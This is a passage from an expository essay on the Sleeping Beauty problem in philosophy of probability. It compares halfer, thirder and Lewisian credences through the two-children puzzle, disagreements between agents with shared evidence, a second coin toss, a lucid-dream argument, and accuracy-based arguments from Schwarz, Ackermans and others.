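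The natural calculation gives 1/3, because the information rules out two boys and leaves three equally likely combinations. Gardner originally gave this answer, but later agreed that the question was ambiguous. If you ask a mother whether she has at least one girl and she says yes, the answer is 1/3. If you instead meet her walking with one of her children, chosen at random, and that child is a girl, the answer is 1/2. A mother with one child of each sex might have brought the boy, so a mixed family is only half as likely to produce this meeting as a family with two girls.

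The first conversation matches the Halfer Rule, under which Beauty treats seeing heads as if someone had checked both coins for at least one heads. The walk matches the Sampling Rule. Beauty's situation is more like the walk in one respect, because the researchers weren't looking for heads and would have shown her tails just as readily. This similarity counts against the Halfer Rule's credence of 1/3.

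It also seems to help the Lewisian with the cost-cutting schedule. The psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk imagined a society in which parents always prefer to take a boy for a walk. With the sexes reversed, a mother with one child of each sex always brings the girl. Meeting a mother with a girl then rules out only the case of two boys, so the probability of two girls is 1/3. What you should infer from seeing the girl depends on whether the mother would have brought a boy. A Lewisian can say that Beauty's credence depends in the same way on whether the researchers would have woken her to see tails.

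But each family in the puzzle goes for one walk, while Beauty may wake twice. To make the cases more alike, suppose a mother walks with her older child on Monday and her younger child on Tuesday. A neighbor who has lost track of the day looks out the window and sees a girl. Whether she is the older or the younger child, the other child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, so the answer is 1/2 even though no one chose a child at random.

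Now suppose the mother leaves boys at home, so nobody goes for a walk on a day set aside for a boy. The neighbor who sees a girl should still say 1/2. If the other child were a boy, the neighbor would see an empty street on the other day instead of a boy, but the girl's walk would be the same.

| How one learns about a girl | Probability of two girls |
|---|---|
| The mother says that she has at least one | 1/3 |
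| One walk, with a child chosen at random | 1/2 |
| One walk, with a girl whenever possible | 1/3 |
| A walk each day, with a different child | 1/2 |
| The same, but boys stay at home | 1/2 |

The preference for girls matters in Bar-Hillel and Falk's kind of society because the mother of a mixed family brings the girl instead of the boy, which makes meeting a girl more likely. The cost-cutting schedule only removes tails wakings, as the last mother removes the boys' walks, and doesn't put heads wakings in their place. So the two-children puzzle supports the general point that selection can matter, but not the change the Lewisian needs.

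She can object that the neighbor might have looked out at an empty street, while Beauty could never have found herself asleep. We can meet this objection by giving the neighbor a dog that barks at everyone who passes, and having him look out only when it barks. If boys stay at home, he sees one girl when the family is mixed and two when it has two girls. Suppose he remembers whether the dog has barked before, but doesn't know what day it is. At the first bark, his credence in two girls should be 1/3, since all three kinds of family with a girl produce a first bark. At a second bark, he can be certain there are two girls.

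If he can't remember whether there was an earlier bark, he is in Beauty's position. His credence in two girls should apparently be an average of 1/3 and 1, weighted by how likely he thinks this is to be the first bark or the second. The thirder's weights are 3/4 and 1/4, which give 1/2. Any halfer who says 1/3 but admits that this may be the second bark has to reject part of this reasoning. A Lewisian would lower her credence to 1/5 on learning that it was the first bark. Someone who follows the Halfer Rule would stay at 1/3 and deny that her credence before learning this had to be an average.

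Halfers resist Elga's argument about Monday in Classic in the same two ways. Once the puzzle allows two observations and a lapse of memory, it no longer gives an independent answer. It still separates the two schedules, because even someone who doesn't side with thirders can see that choosing a child at random, preferring girls, and leaving boys at home are three different procedures.

### Two people with the same evidence

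Under Toggled, the Sampling Rule made Beauty disagree with the technician, although they had the same information. John Pittard defends disagreements of this kind in a 2015 paper, *When Beauties Disagree*.

A game with four players, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, shows how one can arise between two participants in the same experiment. The researchers choose one player at random as the "regular" and wake that player on three nights, each time with a different one of the other three, in random order. They erase the regular's memory after each night, so every waking feels like the first, and nobody knows which night it is.

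Ben wakes and finds himself with Ann. They both know the rules, so they know that one of them is the regular. How confident should Ben be that it is him?

- Thirder Rule: Ben meets Ann once if he is the regular and once if she is. Both possibilities have weight 1/4, so his credence that he is the regular is 1/2.
- Halfer Rule: he strikes out the worlds in which Cara or Dan is the regular, since he wouldn't meet Ann in those. Two equally likely worlds remain, so his credence is also 1/2.
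- Sampling Rule: if he is the regular, only a third of his wakings are with Ann. If she is the regular, his single waking is with her. The weights are 1/12 and 1/4, so his credence that he is the regular is 1/4, and his credence that Ann is the regular is 3/4.

Ann can reason the same way. If they both follow the Sampling Rule, each is 75 percent confident that the other is the regular. However long they discuss the rules, they won't find anything that one knows and the other doesn't.

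| Ben's credence that he is the regular | Before he sees his companion | After he sees Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sampling Rule | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Halfer Rule lets Ann and Ben agree, but only because Ben's credence jumps from 1/4 to 1/2 when he sees Ann, as it would have if he had seen Cara or Dan. A halfer can therefore avoid either the disagreement or another foreseeable change in credence, but not both.

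More players make the disagreement more extreme. With 1,001 players and a regular who wakes on 1,000 nights, each person who follows the Sampling Rule has credence 1/1,001 that they are the regular and 1,000/1,001 that the other person is.

A seller could profit from this disagreement too. She could sell Ben a 3-dollar ticket that pays 4 dollars if Ann is the regular, and sell Ann a 3-dollar ticket that pays 4 dollars if Ben is. Both would consider the price fair, but the seller takes in 6 dollars and pays out 4. If she sells tickets only when Ann and Ben are together, each buys at most one per game, so repeated bets don't explain the loss.

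Counting doesn't support their confidence either. In 4,000 games, Ann and Ben will meet in about 2,000, and each will be the regular in half of those. Since they meet at most once in a game, counting meetings gives the same result as counting games.

Pittard calls situations where such a disagreement is reasonable "robustly perspectival". Conitzer notes that Pittard justifies his credences with a selection procedure like the one behind the Sampling Rule. In our game, Ben can say that if he were the regular, he might now be facing Cara or Dan instead of Ann, but if Ann is the regular, he could only be facing her. Ann can say the same with the names reversed. On this view, each is right to give special weight to how his or her own waking came about.

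To see what might make this acceptable, Conitzer compares it with a question Caspar Hare discusses, about two people who each believe they are "the one with present experiences". They probably can't reach full agreement, and Hare concludes that each should accept that the other is right from the other's point of view. But the researchers could settle a bet between Ann and Ben by looking up who was the regular, while no neutral observer could settle one between Hare's two people. Ann's and Ben's credences concern a plain fact about the experiment, so it is much harder to say that both are right.

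*Is Disagreement While Sharing All Information Possible in Anthropic Problems?*, a post on LessWrong, gives a longer defense. In its example, researchers clone you in your sleep if a coin lands tails, and put the clone in a second, identical room. Your friend then picks one of the rooms at random and finds you there. Her credence in heads should be 1/3, since one room would have been empty if the coin had landed heads. The post argues that yours should still be 1/2, because you had an even chance of seeing her whether the coin landed heads or tails.

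According to the post, you and your friend are answering different questions. She has learned that the room she chose contains a participant, while you have learned that she chose the room containing *you*. Telling her "It's me" gives her no information, since a clone would say it too. In support of your answer, the post argues that if you repeated the experiment many times and followed your own experience from one morning to the next, about half your mornings would come after heads.

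This frequency is calculated along a single line of experience through each cloning, so it counts one morning per toss. A thirder has no reason to accept that way of counting. The point about "me" is also weaker for Ann and Ben, who are not duplicates. They meet at most once per game, so when Ben speaks of "this waking of mine", Ann can identify the same occasion as "the night I met Ben". Ben seems to have no information that he can't share with her.

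Someone who follows the Halfer Rule can agree with the friend, although the post claims that any halfer must disagree with her. Before anyone enters, your credence in heads is 1/2. When you see your friend, you rule out the heads world in which she picked the empty room, and your credence falls to 1/3. The trouble is that it would also fall to 1/3 if she didn't appear, because you would then rule out the heads world in which she picked your room. After tails, one of the two participants sees her and the other doesn't, so neither observation rules out a tails world.

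A commenter on the post describes a version without clones. Alice wakes once after heads and twice after tails, as in Classic, while Bob wakes on one random day in either case. If they meet, Bob's credence in heads should be 1/3. Alice's is also 1/3 if she is a thirder, but stays at 1/2 if she follows the Sampling Rule. The commenter takes this as evidence for thirding. The post's author replies that the disagreement is peculiar but valid, because for Alice the meeting happens on this particular waking, while for Bob it happens on one of her wakings.

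### A second toss on Tuesday

In 2012, Titelbaum described a problem that he thought was especially embarrassing for double halfers. He starts from Classic, with the coin tossed on Monday night or later on Monday, and adds a second fair coin tossed on Tuesday. The second toss affects nothing, and the researchers make it even if Beauty is asleep. Titelbaum asks how confident Beauty should be, when she wakes without knowing the day, that *today's* coin will land heads.

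Beauty's credence that today's coin lands heads should, it seems, be 1/2. Today's coin lands heads only if it is Monday and Monday's coin lands heads, or it is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin lands heads. A halfer gives the first possibility 1/2, since Beauty is woken only on Monday if Monday's coin lands heads. Any credence she gives the second possibility brings the total above 1/2. If she has equal credence in the two wakings that follow when Monday's coin lands tails, she gives Tuesday 1/4 and heads on Tuesday 1/8, for a total of 5/8. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

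Titelbaum imagines the researchers handing Beauty the coin that they will toss in ten minutes. They assure her that it is fair and that its result has no influence on her present condition, and they add, "Heck, if you like you can be the one to flip it" (quoted in Ackermans 2025, *A double-halfer embarrassment*). She is still supposed to be more than 50 percent confident that it will land heads.

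The result applies to Lewisians too, but they already accept a credence of 2/3 in a future toss. Double halfers reject that credence because they think nothing about sleep or the day of the week should move Beauty's credence from 1/2 for a fair coin. The 5/8 therefore conflicts with their main reason for disagreeing with David Lewis. A steadfast halfer avoids the 5/8 by being certain that it is Monday. In *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, Pust also mentions Peter Lewis, who might reject the calculation because he denies that a proposition must be at least as probable as anything that entails it.

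Pust accepts the calculation for other halfers but denies that it embarrasses them more than thirders. He looks at direct inference, the setting of credences by known chances, as in the Principal Principle. Beauty knows that today's coin is fair, which suggests 1/2. She also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole:

- a 1/2 chance that she is awake for only one toss, which lands heads;
- a 1/4 chance that she is awake for two tosses, one of which lands heads;
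- a 1/4 chance that she is awake for two tosses, neither of which lands heads.

Today's coin is certain to land heads in the first case and has an even chance of being the heads toss in the second. This gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. When two such inferences conflict, the usual advice is to prefer the one based on more specific information, but Pust argues that neither is more specific, because one uses a property of tosses within experiments and the other a property of experiments. He concludes that each inference undermines the other, so direct inference supports neither the thirder's 1/2 nor the halfer's 5/8.

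Ackermans replies that the two inferences are not equally good. The first case in the list occurs exactly when Monday's coin lands heads, so giving it credence 1/2 after waking assumes the halfer's answer to the original problem. A thirder thinks that being awake today is evidence against that case, and so has a reason to reject the second inference while keeping the first. A double halfer has to do the reverse, letting the known chance fix her credence in Monday's coin but not in the coin she is holding. Ackermans finds no argument for doing this.

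A halfer won't accept the thirder's reason, since she denies that being awake is evidence about Monday's coin. But Titelbaum's case gives the double halfer a problem that Pust's reply doesn't remove. Her credence that today's coin will land heads is 5/8, yet she knows that it would become 1/2 whether she learned that it is Monday or that it is Tuesday. A Lewisian's credence would become 2/3 if she learned that it is Monday and 1/2 if she learned that it is Tuesday, and these average to 5/8 when weighted by her credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in those days.

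## Dreams, accuracy and a reason for the schedule to matter

A Lewisian halfer can accept 1/3 in Dorr's case and still answer 1/2 in Classic, because Dorr has the researchers wake Beauty on both days. Ackermans therefore keeps the waking days of Classic and changes only what happens while Beauty sleeps. Early each morning, before the researchers might wake her, Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming. She can reason about probabilities as well in the dream as when awake.

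| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | dreams, then wakes | dreams, then sleeps on |
| Tails | dreams, then wakes | dreams, then wakes |

The researchers erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, so in both dreams the last day she remembers is Sunday. In Classic as described so far, she forgot Monday only after tails. That made no difference while she slept without dreaming on a heads Tuesday, but if she dreamed that day and remembered Monday, she would know it was Tuesday.

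### From the dream to the waking

The argument goes as follows.

1. While she dreams, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. She has the dream on both days whichever way the coin lands, so it tells her nothing about the coin.
2. She doesn't know what day it is, so she has some credence in heads-Tuesday. Heads-Monday and heads-Tuesday share 1/2 between them, which leaves less than 1/2 for heads-Monday.
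3. The researchers wake her. This rules out heads-Tuesday and nothing else.
4. She conditionalizes. If her dreaming credence in heads-Tuesday was x, her credence in heads is now (1/2 − x)/(1 − x), which is below 1/2 for any x above 0.

If x is 0.1, for example, her credence in heads falls to 4/9. To reach 1/3, Ackermans adds two assumptions about the dream: that she thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely, and that she treats the day and the coin as independent. Each of the four possibilities then has credence 1/4, and waking leaves heads with 1/4 out of 3/4. (The first version of the argument, which Ackermans posted in February 2024, went to 1/3 directly and relied on a principle of indifference. The 2026 version gets below 1/2 without one.)

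The arithmetic is the same as Horgan's. But Horgan's Beauty had to work out what she would believe without the fact that she was awake, while the dreaming Beauty actually has these credences a few minutes before she wakes. Pust's objections to Horgan's kind of updating therefore don't apply.

A Lewisian will find it hard to reject step 1. Lewis held that only new relevant evidence should change a credence, and that waking gives Beauty none. In the dream, she has all the evidence she will have on waking except that the researchers have woken her. If that fact is irrelevant, as Lewis thought, her credence in heads during the dream must also be 1/2. She has lost her belief that it is Sunday, and changes in belief about the time can upset conditionalization, but they are usually harmless. Someone who knows at noon that it is noon will have lost that belief by 12:05, but she can keep her opinion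 about a past election.

She could reject step 2 by being certain in the dream that it is Monday. She would then be a steadfast halfer, who learns nothing from waking or from being told the date, so her credence in heads would never rise to Lewis's 2/3.

As for step 4, some philosophers require conditionalization only when the things one might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every case. Beauty's don't cover every case, because she can never learn that she is sleeping through a heads Tuesday. Ackermans replies that the usual repair is to condition on "I learn that E" instead of on E, which changes nothing here because Beauty learns that the researchers have woken her if and only if they have. To keep her credence in heads at 1/2, she would have to move all her credence in heads-Tuesday to heads-Monday, as the Halfer Rule requires and Lewisians refuse to do.

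### Whether the dream changes the problem

Halfers can still accept all this for a Beauty who dreams but deny that it applies to one who doesn't. They can't use Bradley's objection to Dorr, because the dreamer has no more chance than the original Beauty of finding out that it is a heads Tuesday. They might say instead that people don't form rational beliefs in dreams. Ackermans answers that this would severely restrict the norms of rationality, since Bayesians also apply them to teams of scientists and to artificial intelligence, which are never awake in the relevant sense.

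The more important reply is that, once awake, the Beauty who dreamed and the Beauty who didn't have the same relevant evidence. A memory of dreaming would bear on the coin if the researchers caused dreams only after heads, or if someone had whispered the result in her ear, but nothing like that happens here. So anyone who thinks evidence determines which credences are rational must say that both should have the same credence in heads.

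A halfer who rejects that principle can say that the route to a belief also matters. But then the dreamer can reach 1/2 by updating directly from Sunday or 1/3 by going by way of the dream, and the halfer has to say that the second route is better. Ackermans asks why a Beauty who hasn't dreamed shouldn't take that route too, since she can easily work out what she would have believed.

A partial answer is that Beauty can also imagine dreaming only on mornings when the researchers are going to wake her. A halfer would give heads 1/2 in that dream, and Beauty would then learn nothing from waking. The imagined dreams therefore support different credences, and she needs a reason to rely on one of them. Ackermans's dream has the advantage that thirders and Lewisians agree about what she should believe during it. The halfer still has to explain why an uninformative dream should affect her credence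 after she wakes.

### Judging a belief in advance

In Schwarz's explanation, Beauty needs a fallback because the ideal rules for changing one's mind assume that nobody loses information. If the coin lands tails, she loses whatever she learns on Monday and wakes on Tuesday in the same state as she did on Monday. Schwarz proposes that she should wake with the beliefs that have the highest expected accuracy as judged on Sunday.

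Accuracy here means closeness to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. This measure is strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be less inaccurate than any alternative. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, illustrate the idea with a weather forecaster who is 80 percent confident of rain. Her expected squared error is 0.16 if she announces 80 percent and 0.20 if she announces 100 percent, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If the measure were the absolute difference instead, the figures would be 0.32 and 0.20, and she would expect a better score from announcing 100 percent.

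Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, in ordinary cases, conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy by any strictly proper measure. Schwarz's standard therefore agrees with conditionalization in those cases, and it also applies to cases where conditionalization fails.

In the first case, Beauty considers only her next waking. On Sunday she is sure that it will be on Monday, and she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The beliefs with the highest expected accuracy are then 1/2 in heads-Monday and 1/2 in tails-Monday, which is steadfast halfing. Schwarz thinks this would be the right answer if she could be sure of keeping her memories.

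To see what the memory loss changes, suppose she knows all along that the coin landed tails. Any belief about the day that she wakes with on Monday will recur on Tuesday. If she is certain that it is Monday, her squared error is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. If her credence in Monday is 1/2, it is 1/4 on each day, or 1/2 in total. Schwarz concludes that when a belief is going to occur more than once whatever she does, all its occurrences should count equally in assessing it. Schwarz calls this situation doxastic fission, because one state of belief splits into two successors. (An earlier blog post, *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, contrasts this model with the more popular view that Beauty has merely lost track of time.)

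In Classic, though, the belief recurs only after tails, and nobody tampers with her memory after heads. Schwarz argues that this doesn't make it rational for her to be a steadfast halfer after heads, because what is rational can't depend on a coin toss whose result she doesn't know. If it could, the best belief after heads would be certainty that the coin had landed heads, and someone who held that belief dogmatically would count as rational through luck.

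### Adding errors or averaging them

It remains to weigh the single waking after heads against the two after tails. Let h be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes. Her squared error is (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads, and h² on each waking if it landed tails. She can combine these in two ways:

- Adding: 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × (h² + h²)
- Averaging: 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × (h² + h²)/2

An expression of the form a(1 − h)² + bh² is lowest when h = a/(a + b). For adding, a is 1/2 and b is 1, so the best credence is 1/3. For averaging, both are 1/2, so the best credence is 1/2. Kierland and Monton compare the two standard answers directly:

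| Expected squared error | If she answers 1/3 | If she answers 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| Averaging | 5/18 | 1/4 |

They think both goals are permissible. Beauty may want her opinions as a whole to be as accurate as possible, which favors adding the errors from both wakings. Or she may care only about the opinion she has now. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, her best estimate of that opinion's error after tails is the average of the errors at the two wakings.

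Schwarz argues that averaging is the right choice. Suppose a machine will scan someone tonight, destroy his body, and rebuild him on a distant moon. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build a second copy on another moon. If he added, he would wake with credence 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, people would become more and more confident in versions of quantum mechanics in which they constantly split, with no evidence except the passing of time. Averaging avoids this and keeps his credence at 1/2, as Reflection requires.

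Schwarz also objects that if accuracy scores are positive, adding them makes many badly mistaken copies better than one well-informed person. This objection is weaker because Beauty isn't choosing between more and fewer believers. The coin determines how often she wakes, and a fixed bonus for each waking would not change which credence scores best.

A thirder might prefer to add errors only over wakings of the same person. Builes understands adding this way in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*. It gives 1/3 for Beauty but 1/2 for someone who may have a duplicate, and Builes points out the awkward result that Beauty's credence in heads can depend on her views about personal identity. If a surgeon replaces half of her body before Tuesday after tails, and she is evenly divided on whether the Tuesday woman would still be her, her credence should be 5/12, halfway between the two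 answers. She could then change it by reading journal articles on personal identity, though these have nothing to do with the coin. The thirder can avoid this by adding over everyone who shares the belief, but must then accept what Schwarz says about the splitting worlds.

Builes also favors averaging, but for almost the opposite reason to Schwarz. On Builes's view, only a person's present state of mind bears on what she should believe now, and neither her past beliefs nor her identity over time matters. This leads to double halfing: once Beauty knows that it is Monday, only one possible waking remains in each world, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Schwarz instead evaluates Beauty's later beliefs from the standpoint of Sunday. If the coin lands tails, she will have one belief when she hears "Monday" and another when she hears "Tuesday", and the two split the weight of tails equally.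 The Monday belief therefore gets weight 1/2 from heads and 1/4 from tails, which gives Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads.

In 2022 Kim argued that halfing fails even when inaccuracy is averaged, if Beauty uses the present chances to calculate her expected error. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in heads-Monday and 1/4 each in tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday. Her expected total squared error is 5/8 if today is Monday, when the toss is still to come, and 7/8 if it is Tuesday. Credences of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, in the same order, would lower these to 19/32 and 27/32. This comparison weights heads and tails equally on Monday, which a Lewisian refuses to do. It is more troubling for a double halfer, who agrees that heads and tails deserve equal weight once Beauty knows it is Monday.

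### Toggled and Informed again

Averaging gives different answers in Toggled and in Informed, where the researchers also wake Beauty on the unused heads day and tell her the result.

- Toggled: after heads she has one waking, with error (1 − h)². After tails she has two, with average error h². The expected error is 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × h², so the best credence is 1/2.
- Informed: after heads she has two wakings, and on one of them she knows the result and makes no error. Her average error after heads is therefore (1 − h)²/2. The expected error is 1/4 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × h², so the best credence is 1/3.

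In Informed, averaging the errors across wakings gives a credence of 1/3 in Heads an expected error of 1/6, compared with 3/16 for a credence of 1/2. If the errors are added instead, 1/3 has the lowest expected error under both schedules, because the waking on which Beauty knows the result adds nothing to the sum.

Averaging gives the same answers as the Sampling Rule here, and adding gives the same answers as the Thirder Rule. These matches hold in general, because each method weights the worlds exactly as its rule does. Schwarz notes the result for Informed, and says that the standard does support halfing in Titelbaum's colored-paper case.

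Schwarz's account gives the Lewisian a reason for what had looked arbitrary. Earlier she had to treat her present waking as a random draw from a pool, though nobody had drawn it. On Schwarz's account, Beauty instead chooses on Sunday how to form beliefs for a whole set of wakings, and the more wakings a world contains, the less each one counts. Schwarz answers Dorr in the same way. If the researchers reset Beauty's memory and wake her on both days however the coin lands, she knows on Sunday that her new belief will occur twice either way. She has the same evidence about the coin as in the original case, but should update differently.

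### Believing against the evidence

A serious drawback of this defense is that it makes Beauty's credence in heads differ from the degree to which her evidence supports it. Schwarz agrees with thirders that her evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3, and reaches that figure much as Russell does with the index cards, but thinks her credence should be 1/2.

So Schwarz has to reject evidentialism, the view that rational belief is proportioned to one's present evidence. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) argues against it. Suppose you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and switch it on. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, so your present evidence arguably doesn't favor being the person over being the brain. But you knew on Monday that you were an ordinary person, and everything since then has gone as you expected.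 Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are. If you didn't, your beliefs would foreseeably move away from the truth, and a bookmaker could profit from the change.

You could also deceive yourself on purpose. Someone with a worrying lump in her neck could have a hundred duplicates of herself made, each with a harmless lump, and then conclude that hers was probably harmless.

Evidentialists can reply that past beliefs matter only if they leave a trace in the present. Schwarz responds with a more everyday example, in which you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out. You should now believe that the box contains one apple, and it is hard to explain why without saying that you should have kept the earlier information.

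These cases make a fair argument against evidentialism, but they don't establish halfing. In the vat case you can keep a belief that you know to be true, and you don't have to choose between adding and averaging. In another of Schwarz's examples, which is closer to Beauty's situation, a coin has a 99 percent chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, you wake in one of 100 rooms, and 99 copies of your friend Pedro wake in the others. If it lands tails, there is one Pedro and 99 copies of you.

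When you wake and find that you aren't Pedro, your evidence supports heads only to degree 1/2, since 0.99 × 1/100 equals 0.01 × 99/100. Schwarz would have you stay at 0.99, which is also the result of averaging over your copies, whereas adding gives 1/2. Both are ways of judging the belief in advance, so someone who rejects evidentialism can use either. Rejecting it therefore allows halfing, but only averaging leads to it, since adding gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads.

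Betting doesn't settle the matter either. Schwarz grants that a bookmaker can exploit a halfer, but constructs bets that exploit a thirder too. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays her 8 dollars on heads and costs her 7 on tails. Each time she wakes, she may say "deal". If the coin landed heads, this costs her 9 dollars. If it landed tails, she earns 6 dollars in total, but only if she says it on both days. A thirder who is sure that she would say it on both days expects to gain 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 9, or 1 dollar, from saying it. She therefore says it, and loses 1 dollar overall either way. She could protect herself by crediting each "deal" with only half of the 6 dollars, much as a halfer protects herself by allowing for repeated bets.

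### Which wakings to average

Ackermans objects to the averaging itself. Schwarz averages over every occasion on which Beauty's beliefs come directly from her Sunday state, so the answer depends on exactly when the researchers erase her memory, and the classic papers differ on when they do.

| Version | When she loses her memories | Heads, by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, after tails only | 1/2 |
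| Lewis | Monday night, after heads or tails | 1/3 |
| Elga | after every waking | 3/7 |

In Lewis's version, a Beauty who wakes on Wednesday after heads remembers nothing since Sunday, so her Wednesday beliefs also come directly from Sunday and take half the weight of heads. Monday is left with 1/4, and the two tails wakings have 1/2 between them, so her credence in heads is 1/3. In Elga's version, she also remembers nothing since Sunday when she wakes on Wednesday after tails. Each tails waking then gets 1/6, and her credence in heads is 1/4 out of 7/12, or 3/7. The three versions differ only in what she remembers on Wednesday, when she knows that the experiment is over. According to Ackermans, no one who used Schwarz's version had mentioned the difference before.

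Ackermans has a second example that works even if one refuses to count Wednesday. Suppose that after tails the researchers wake Beauty on a million days. From the third day on they tell her the date at once, so she is in doubt only on the first two, as in Classic. Those two wakings have a combined weight of one in a million, compared with 1/2 for the heads waking. Averaging makes her 99.9998 percent confident of heads when she wakes in doubt, because of the 999,998 other days on which she would be certain of tails.

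Ackermans suggests a better principle for the halfer. Beauty should average only over wakings that she can't tell apart, because those are the only wakings on which she must have the same beliefs, and then add up the results for the different groups. Wednesday and the 999,998 informed days now form groups of their own, so they don't affect the others. Her credence in Heads on waking is then 1/2 in all three versions of Classic and in the case with a million days. If she hears a little later that it is Monday, each possible state has a single successor, so she conditionalizes and her credence rises to 2/3.

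The improved principle also answers the dream argument. If Beauty dreams every morning, her first beliefs after Sunday occur twice whichever way the coin lands. She assigns 1/4 to each of the four possibilities, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3 when the researchers wake her. If she doesn't dream, her first new beliefs occur once after heads and twice after tails, and her credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes. Ackermans considers this the most plausible defense of Lewisian halfing.

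It has a further problem, according to Ackermans. If accuracy is what matters, Beauty should also care about the accuracy of her beliefs a few minutes later, when she hears that it is Monday. She knows that she will conditionalize then, so her credences on waking determine the later ones. With squared error and equal weight for the two stages, the best credences on waking are about 0.42 in heads-Monday, 0.33 in tails-Monday and 0.24 in tails-Tuesday, which make her neither a halfer nor a thirder. Adding avoids this problem, because 1/3 on waking and 1/2 after the announcement are each best at their own stage, and conditionalizing takes her from the first to the second.

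The figure of 0.42 depends on the weights. The more the later stage counts, the closer her waking credence in heads comes to 3/8. Schwarz could consider only the first new beliefs, and does reject averaging over whole futures. If heads meant that Beauty would die soon after waking, and tails that she would live for decades, averaging over her whole life would make her confident of heads. That is a good reason not to average over decades, but it doesn't explain why she should ignore a belief she will have in five minutes.

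The improved principle is also very sensitive to delays, though Ackermans doesn't mention this. If the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday as soon as she wakes, heads-Monday and tails-Monday are each in a group of one, so they get equal weight and her credence in heads is 1/2. If the researchers wait a second, her credence is 2/3. In Informed, it is 1/2 if they announce "heads" at once on the unused day, and 1/3 if there is a moment of doubt first. With no delay, the principle agrees with the Halfer Rule, so it also gives 1/3 for a match in Conitzer's two-coin experiment if she sees the coin immediately. Schwarz's original averaging gives the same answers with or without the delay, but only by bringing back the distant wakings that caused the other problems.

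### What is left of the halfer's case

By appealing to accuracy, the Lewisian can give a reason, previously missing, why Beauty's credence might depend on wakings that Beauty knows are not the present one. This reason is only as good as the decision to give each waking less weight when there are more of them. As Ackermans observes, Beauty is as likely, judged from Sunday, to face the single heads waking as both tails wakings. It is hard to see why an error on Tuesday should make an error on Monday matter less.

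The oddity is clearest under Toggled when the researchers tell her the date immediately. In 400 runs she will be awake on about 300 Mondays, 100 of them after heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2, as it should be under Schwarz's averaging, her squared errors on those Mondays add up to 75. The technician who sees her through the window has credence 1/3, and his squared errors add up to about 67. The totals are the same for Tuesdays. Each run has only one Monday, so the technician's lower total doesn't come from counting the same belief twice.

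The halfer has a stronger case in Classic, because there the two tails wakings do share one belief. Someone who wants that belief to be accurate per toss, and not per waking, can consistently wake with credence 1/2, as Kierland and Monton allow. But she must then either admit that her evidence supports 1/3 or deny, with Builes, that one can treat self-locating evidence in the usual way. The question of what to average over comes up again when the experiment is repeated. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers two runs in a row and several ways of combining the errors. If Beauty averages the errors within each run, her credence stays at 1/2. If she averages them over all the wakings in both runs, it becomes 5/12, as on Bostrom's view. If she adds them, it is 1/3 however many runs there are.
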